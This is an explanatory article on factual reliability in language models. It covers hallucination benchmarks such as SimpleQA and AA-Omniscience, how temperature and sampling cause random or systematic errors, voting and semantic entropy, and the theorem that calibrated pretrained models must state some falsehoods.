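# Prompting, fine-tuning and long context as routes to factual reliability in language models

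## What factual reliability means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its wrong answers to factual questions read as smoothly as its right ones, so tone gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Factual reliability is the degree to which a reader can depend on what a model states as fact. Developers and users commonly try to improve it by rewording the prompt, training the model further, or putting the relevant text into the prompt.

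### Where a model's facts come from

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer w₁w₂…wₙ is therefore the product p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁), where each factor also depends on the prompt. The *learned distribution* consists of these probabilities over tokens, and therefore over answers. The software usually *samples*, which means it picks each token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them.

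The learned distribution comes first from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the tokens that came next in the text. This procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. *Fine-tuning* is any later training that changes the weights, whether on sample answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for answers that a grader accepts.

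When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the prompt varies. The prompt holds the question, any instructions, and sometimes whole documents. Its length is limited by the *context window*, the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at once.

A fact in an answer can come from the model's weights or from the prompt. If the model learned the fact well enough in training, it can produce it without help. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls this parametric factuality, because weights are also called parameters. If the fact is in the prompt, the model only has to find it and use it. An application that runs a web search and pastes the results into the prompt works this way, even if its user sees only a question and a reply. Knowledge in the weights can be missing, imprecise or out of date. When the fact is supplied in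 the prompt, the text can be false or the model can overlook the relevant line.

Test designers therefore try to isolate one source at a time. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, because a model was probably trained on Wikipedia's contents. If the model then answers incorrectly without web search, recall is probably at fault.

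Prompting changes the text on which the model's probabilities depend, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the probabilities for every later prompt. Long context also leaves the weights unchanged, but it supplies the source text, so the model can find a fact there instead of recalling it.

### Right, wrong and declined

One question in SimpleQA, a test set that OpenAI published in 2024, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno, so a model that gives this name is correct. A model that gives another engineer's name is wrong, and the error is a *hallucination* because the model presents a plausible but false name as fact. An answer of "I don't know" is an *abstention*, which is neither right nor wrong.

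Suppose the prompt includes a web page that wrongly credits the award to somebody else. A reply that gives the name on the page is false but *faithful*, because it agrees with the supplied text. The correct answer, "Michio Sugeno", would be unfaithful because it contradicts the page. Terminology varies across the field. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, uses "hallucination" for contradiction of the input or the training data, and keeps "factuality" for agreement with the facts of the world.

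*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a model states or assigns to its answers match how often those answers are true. It can only be measured over many questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time, for example if it gives each answer a 30% chance of being correct and 30% of its answers are correct.

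*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and *error rate* is the share it answers wrongly. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline to answer, so they can rank two models differently. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, while model B answers 50 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 45. Model A then has the higher accuracy but also the higher error rate.

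| Measure | How to work it out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 5% |
| Correct given attempted | right ÷ questions answered | 60% | 91% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ responses that were not correct | 40 ÷ 40 = 100% | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
| Right minus wrong | per 100 questions | 20 | 45 |

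Model A has higher accuracy than Model B but does worse on every other measure. Even so, the two might not differ in knowledge. If B had guessed on the 45 questions it declined and got ten right, its results would be identical to A's.

Whether such guesses are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 5L, so B does better when L exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least a third as harmful as a right answer is useful. For a single question with probability q of being answered correctly, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when q exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% at L = 1 and 90% at L = 9. Plain accuracy sets L to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected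 score than abstaining, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-based leaderboards reward guessing.

The Omniscience hallucination rate, named after the AA-Omniscience benchmark, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. B's rate is 10% because it answered 5 of 50 such questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up 9% of the answers it gave and 5% of all questions. A's rate of 100% means that it never declined when it lacked the right answer, not that all its answers were false.

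Two OpenAI models are similar to this invented pair. OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives it a score of −51, compared with −4 for the newer model.

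### How SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience work

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Human annotators wrote the questions and provided a supporting web page for each answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). They could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous or sources contradicted each other.

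A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is graded incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged, for example if it names the right footballer but adds that another man may have scored.

Wei and colleagues offer the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, as a single measure. They acknowledge a loophole, which is that a model scoring below 50% always gains by answering when it is at least half sure. The threshold is in fact lower. With c right answers out of m attempts on n questions, the F-score is 2c/(n + m), and one more attempt raises it, on average, if the chance of success exceeds half the current score. A model at 40% therefore gains from any guess with better than a one-in-five chance. The effect is visible in the original results,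 where GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, although GPT-4o was wrong on 61% of the questions and Claude on 36%. As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest the penalty described above and let the user choose its size. At a penalty of 9, none of the eight models they tested would have had a positive score.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that the test set had wrong reference answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A third of all answers were dates. Their cleaned version keeps 1,000 questions, balances the topics and answer types, and accepts numerical answers within a range instead of requiring an exact figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score barely changed, from 55.1 on the old set to 55.6 on the new one, partly because the cleaning removed easy questions along with bad ones.

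AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, focuses less on trivia and more on working knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe an original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models must give, for example, the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place or the JavaScript error that a particular operation throws. An automated system built on GPT-5, rather than human annotators, drew the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models of the GPT-5 family.

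The model under test gets no documents and no search tool. It does get an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the score reflects knowledge in the weights together with the model's response to that instruction. A second model assigns one of four grades: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three figures follow:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
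- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, which means a model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than zero but not suitable everywhere. A misstated load limit for a lift does more harm than a misstated acronym. A model that declines every question scores 0. In the results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so such a model would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the 61% of questions it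 did not get right, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions.

Those scores are from a retired version. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Omniscience v1.1, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* warns against comparing its scores with the old ones. The index is now called the Net Score. Which model ranks first still depends on the measure. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in accuracy and Net Score, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

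Both benchmarks use answers of a few words. For Wei and colleagues, it was an open question whether a model that does well on them also writes a reliable page of prose. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) criticises the practice of testing short and long answers separately. It proposes asking a model the same question once alone and once as one of five questions, to see whether the answer stays the same.

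### Three promises of reliability

People who call a model or a method "reliable" may mean quite different things. The strongest claim they can make is that a particular answer is true. A nurse checking a dose needs that assurance, and no score on other questions can provide it. Good calibration can't provide it either, because an answer that deserves 95% confidence is still sometimes false.

Another promise is that the model will give wrong answers to no more than, say, 5% of questions of a stated kind. This promise is meaningful only with a description of the kind of question and a reason to expect the limit to hold on questions nobody has yet asked, such as a proof with its assumptions given. An observed score is not enough, because a model that errs on 5 of 100 randomly drawn questions could, at the usual 95% confidence, have a true error rate as high as about 11%. A model can also meet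 any limit on errors by declining every question, so one also has to ask how many questions it still answers.

The weakest claim of reliability is that a model, or a method applied to it, made fewer errors on average than the alternative on some test. Nearly every benchmark result is of this type. A model can do well on average and still be undependable on a single problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on elementary problems in groups of four close variants. The best five models solved 96% to 98% of the problems on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and every variant. Most of the failures involved reading images, so the size of the drop may be different for questions of fact.

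SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience deliberately use questions that models tend to get wrong. A 40% error rate on such a set does not predict a 40% error rate in everyday use, where many questions are easier. Similarly, a method that halves errors on these benchmarks may not halve them on the questions a particular hospital or law firm asks.

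## When random sampling causes errors

A model can assign most of its probability to the right answer and still give a wrong one, because the software usually picks tokens at random. Developers can switch this randomness off, which removes the error if the most probable answer is true but makes the model give the same wrong answer every time if it is false.

### From scores to words

At each step a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, gives the formula for a token i with score zᵢ at temperature T:

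pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the conversion, which widens the gaps and changes the probabilities to 91%, 7% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are 52%, 28% and 20%. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy choice*.

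Most software can also remove the least probable tokens from the list. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. With the three tokens above, that temperature raises the leading token's probability from 70% to 86%. The first two tokens now total 97%, so top-p drops the third, and the leading token rises to 89%. These settings remove much of the randomness in the learned distribution, but one answer in nine would still differ from the most probable one.

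Greedy choice takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with token A (60%) or token B (40%). After A, two names are equally likely, so each has a total probability of 30%. After B, only one name can follow, so its total is 40%. Greedy choice starts with A and ends on a 30% answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the ways that decoding, the process of turning probabilities into text, can cause a hallucination, because one very likely token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

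### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the true answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.7. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. The sampled mistakes are *random errors*, which happen when the model samples something other than its most probable answer.

Now suppose the true answer has a probability of 0.3, while one false answer has 0.4 and two others have 0.2 and 0.1. Sampling still gives the true answer 30% of the time, but greedy choice is always wrong. This is a *systematic error* because the most probable answer is false.

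| Temperature | First question: true answer | Second question: true answer | Second question: leading false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 33% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 30% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 23% | 72% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A real set of questions contains both kinds. If 80 out of 100 are like the first question and 20 are like the second, sampling at a temperature of 1 gets 62 right on average and greedy choice gets 80. With 50 of each, both methods get 50 right on average. If more than half the questions are like the second, greedy choice does worse than sampling.

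Random errors matter more in long answers. Suppose a sampled biography contains 20 statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The biography then has a 36% chance of containing no errors. If the truth was the most probable option for all 20 statements, a model that always picked the most probable option would get them all right.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* concludes that a lower temperature can make answers more repeatable but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the weights, so it doesn't count temperature among its methods for reducing hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also notes that decoding methods select tokens by likelihood, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. It adds that decoding can amplify a false association, because later tokens build on earlier ones and the result looks consistent.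 The next section explains why a well-trained model would give false answers a high probability, particularly on rare facts.

### Voting over several samples

Another way to reduce random errors is to sample several answers and take the most common one. For reasoning problems, this technique is called *self-consistency*. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and software compares only the final answers.

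Suppose there are two candidate answers, and each sample has a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority of five independent samples is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each sample has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same calculation gives about 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy by as much as it raised it in the better case. With 25 samples, the chance of a correct vote is 0.85 in the better case and 0.15 in the worse one. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true.

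When there are many candidate answers, the true one can win a vote with much less than half of the probability. If it has a probability of 0.3 and seven false answers have 0.1 each, a single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but a large vote almost always picks the true answer. Voting is therefore most useful when a model's wrong answers are scattered. It also avoids the problem with tokens A and B above, because it counts complete answers, and the answer with a probability of 40% would win a large vote. However, the model has to write its answer many times.

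### Agreement as a warning sign

Disagreement among samples can also reveal likely errors. If ten samples name ten different towns, any one of them is probably wrong. SelfCheckGPT applies this idea to longer texts by collecting several more responses to the same prompt and checking whether they support each sentence of the first.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree, ignoring differences in wording. Software groups answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of samples in group c. Ten matching answers give H = 0, a split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten different answers give 2.30. An application can flag answers when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit, or have the model decline to answer if even two samples disagree.

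All of this detects only whether the learned distribution is spread out. If a false answer has a probability of 0.98, nearly every sample repeats it, and the agreement makes it look reliable.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such repetition happens in open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions using greedy decoding, so random sampling could not have caused the mistakes. They then took the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95 and sampled ten new answers to each of those questions at a temperature of 0.7. In 68.4% of cases the models kept producing the same false name. A high rate isn't surprising, because a four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 81%, and the lower temperature raises it further.

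Semantic entropy was much worse at detecting wrong answers from models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues report its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. The figure was 0.78 for base models, which have had only pretraining, and 0.51 for the fine-tuned versions, barely better than chance. Huang and colleagues also tested five remedies that need no retraining, including voting among samples (self-consistency). None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. The models were small, and the figures for the largest ones may differ. But most people use models with this kind of fine-tuning, so agreement between samples is weaker evidence of truth than experiments on base models suggest.

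### Experiments with temperature

If most of a model's errors are systematic, changing the temperature within the usual range should make little difference to its accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) found this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On questions about real facts, it was right 69.67% of the time at temperature zero and 69.42% of the time at 0.5, averaged over three runs. The margin of error on each figure is more than two percentage points. On matching questions about invented facts, the model scored 66.48% and 66.02%.

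An earlier experiment, reported in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), found a much larger effect. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and every set of questions. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost less. However, the experiment tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise. Some randomness might have helped on the questions that the model had first answered incorrectly.

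Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each combination. The models answered questions from documents in the prompt. A program had generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew the right answers in advance. Some questions were about people or things that weren't in any of the documents, or details that a particular document lacked. A specific answer to one of these counted as a fabrication.

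Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures. Systematic error may explain this. When the documents contain no answer, the right reply is to say so. If the model gives slightly more probability to an invented answer, it produces the invention every time at temperature zero, while sampling sometimes produces the right reply. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception with prompts of 128,000 tokens, fabricating answers to 7.7% of the questions the documents didn't answer at temperature zero and 9.8% at a temperature of 1.

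At temperature zero, models also fell into endless loops up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1. This agrees with an older finding by Holtzman and colleagues, cited in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, that always favouring the most probable words tends to produce repetitive text. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, models often failed to put their answers in the required format when the temperature was raised as high as 10 in a task that involved generating random numbers.

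In Roig's experiment, the choice of model affected accuracy far more than the temperature did. For six models that Roig compares side by side, overall accuracy varied by 1 to 4 percentage points across the four temperatures. The best and worst of the 35 models were 72 points apart.

### Answers that change at temperature zero

Greedy choice should produce the same text every time, but users of online services often find that it doesn't. Rounding causes the differences. A computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first and then added 100, it would get 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that token.

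In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that the order of additions changes because of the load on the server. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it carries out the additions. The text that one person receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The company rejected the common explanation that the order changes because processors working in parallel finish at unpredictable times. As Willison (2025) relates, it pointed out that a typical run of a model contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

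*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, which sells code-editing software, reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts. According to Morph, all the outputs match once the calculations no longer depend on batch size, which adds roughly 34% overhead. Some of the 80 texts may have differed only in wording, not in the facts they stated.

Exact repetition would help a developer reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. In the earlier example, the false answer had a probability of 0.4 and the true one 0.3, a gap too wide for a rounding difference to close. Greedy choice would therefore give the false answer in all 1,000 runs, with or without the correction.

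People who use chatbots through an ordinary website can also get different answers on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed by hand the responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the models were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

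Sampling is only one possible cause of such changes. Companies update their models, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages the next day. Full Fact also found recurring faults that look systematic. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Asking again the next day is unlikely to correct these mistakes.

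### Repeated attempts at easy problems

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test of elementary problems, gives some idea of how much error is random. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, and the prompts within each family differ only in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every prompt, using each provider's default temperature and top-p and no outside tools.

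The family score is the estimated chance that a model succeeds in all of 16 attempts, four at each of four prompts. If the model got prompt j right cⱼ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family score is the product of these chances for the four prompts. This measure is severe, because one wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts reduces the score from 1 to 1/3, and two wrong answers to the same prompt reduce it to 1/15.

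The five best models average 96.9% on single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, they would succeed on all 16 attempts about 60% of the time (0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60), but they actually do so 85.8% of the time. Failures must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts.

Failures are concentrated mostly on individual prompts rather than whole families. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting a prompt right four times in a row. If its failures on the four prompts of a family were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts.

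| Model | One attempt | At least one of four attempts | All four attempts | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Four attempts instead of one raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate by only 0.1 points, so it repeats nearly all of its remaining errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, gains 15 points, which means chance affects its results much more. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

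Reasoning for longer before answering can correct some of the repeated errors, because it changes the text on which the final answer depends. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic problems, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual perception problems.

Misread images account for about 73% of the wrong answers and have little to do with recalling facts. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so failure rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower.

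Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Only 30 of the 108 attempts at it succeeded, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total. Even a vote among all 18 models would have got that variant wrong, unless their wrong answers varied widely.

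## The argument that a well-fitted model must make some facts up

A model can learn a falsehood because its training text repeats it, but removing falsehoods from the text would not prevent every error. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pretrained model that predicts text well enough will state some falsehoods even if it was trained only on true sentences. Their theorem gives a minimum error rate for any type of network and any training method. They later extended it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang to cover prompts, as well as answers such as "I don't know". OpenAI released that version as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

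The theorem is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". It applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, and later training can change whether a model does this.

### Why good prediction leads to invention

Any training text is finite, so it leaves some facts out. This does little harm when a model can work out the missing fact. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has written that down. But it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind arbitrary. Another of their examples is what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why she ate it.

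Arbitrary facts also have many more false versions than true ones. For each person there is one right birthday and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

Pretraining nevertheless rewards guessing. Suppose that, after an unfamiliar name and the words "was born on", the training text continues with a date 99% of the time and with "an unknown date" 1% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the words that came next. If the model gives 99% of its probability to dates, spread evenly over the year, its average penalty is about 5.9. If it gives 99% to "an unknown date" instead, the penalty is about 10.4. Pretraining therefore favours the model that gives most of its probability to dates. When that model completes such a sentence, it produces a date 99% of the time, and the date is nearly always wrong.

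The same probabilities can be useful in a phone keyboard. Kalai and Vempala point out that "sandwich" is a good suggestion after someone types "tuna", but a whole sentence about somebody's tuna sandwich, generated without any preceding text, would almost certainly be false.

### Generating text and judging it

The newer proof compares writing valid text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E.

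Any language model can take this test. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test items on which this rule gives the wrong verdict. The theorem then states:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate here is the chance that a text sampled from the model, with its probabilities unaltered, is an error. The last term, δ, is the *calibration gap*. For the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between the set's share of the model's output and its share of the training distribution.

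The factor of two comes from how the test mixes valid texts and errors. If the rule accepts a false text, that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the rule rejects true texts, the argument depends on calibration. Suppose the rejected true texts make up 20% of the training distribution and therefore 10% of the test. A model with no calibration gap also produces texts below the threshold 20% of the time. True texts below the threshold can make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% must be false texts.

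A single unknown birthday shows how the bound works. There are 364 possible errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". In this example, the training distribution always gives the right date. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

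If the model always answers "I don't know", it puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution never contains. The calibration gap δ is then 1, and the formula gives a number below zero, which is consistent with a model that makes no errors. But δ is also 1 for a model that always gives the same wrong date, so a large gap makes a low error rate possible but does not ensure it.

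### Estimating what the training text left out

To turn this into a floor for a whole class of facts, we need to know how often a model will face a fact that was missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of probability, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught. This is because if the naturalist had set aside one of the 100 at random, its species would have been missing from the other 99 exactly when it was one of those 20. Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen species the *missing mass*.

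Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate* as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training statements. Statements that decline to give an answer don't count as appearances of a fact. If 100 statements give birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. If the other 80 statements were about eight celebrities, 20 of the 28 people would have birthdays that appear only once, but the rate would still be 20% because it is a share of statements.

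The singletons themselves need not cause any errors, since a model can memorise a date it has seen once. Their number matters because it indicates how many people the text never covered. For N training statements about arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for chance, because the singleton rate in a random sample of statements can be above or below the true missing mass.

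The theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of all the others, so the training data contain no information about the missing ones. In the central step of the proof, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training had finished. Neither a more capable network nor a different training method could have predicted them.

### A floor for birthdays

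Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates and the model has no calibration gap. The formula then gives these floors:

| Training statements | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10,000 statements, the allowance for chance is far larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem does not show that the model must make any mistakes, though it could still make many. The minimum error rate it guarantees rises above zero only at about 330,000 statements.

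Kalai and colleagues simplify the result, writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their formula always gives a lower figure, because the term 2/364 subtracts about half a percentage point.

They also prove that the lower bound on the error rate can't be much higher. A model can memorise every date it has seen. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it can decline to answer as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise pick a date at random. This model has no calibration gap, and with 100 million statements its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%.

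The 2024 theorem is not useful for birthdays because, at the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so the theorem subtracts 82 percentage points. It is informative only for facts with a vast number of false versions, such as who ate what and where.

### Does pretraining remove the calibration gap?

The floor falls by one percentage point for every point of δ, so the argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how quickly the pretraining penalty would change if the model scaled all its probabilities above the threshold up or down. Suppose the texts above the threshold get 70% of a model's probability but make up 60% of the training distribution. Scaling their probabilities down to a total of 60% would reduce the model's average penalty. A model that can make this adjustment, and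 has trained until no small change helps, should have a δ of almost zero.

This is a weak requirement because it concerns only one threshold, and even a useless model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. However, the proof refers to the penalty on the whole distribution, while developers can only train on a sample.

A model that only recited its training statements at random would never write anything false. If the missing mass is 20%, the model's calibration gap is also 20%, so the floor on its rate of false statements falls to zero. As OpenAI's preprint notes, such a model fails at the purpose of pretraining, which is to predict new text. It assigns zero probability to true statements it has not seen, and the penalty for that is infinite.

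Experiments support the premise for a related kind of calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any of these answer styles.

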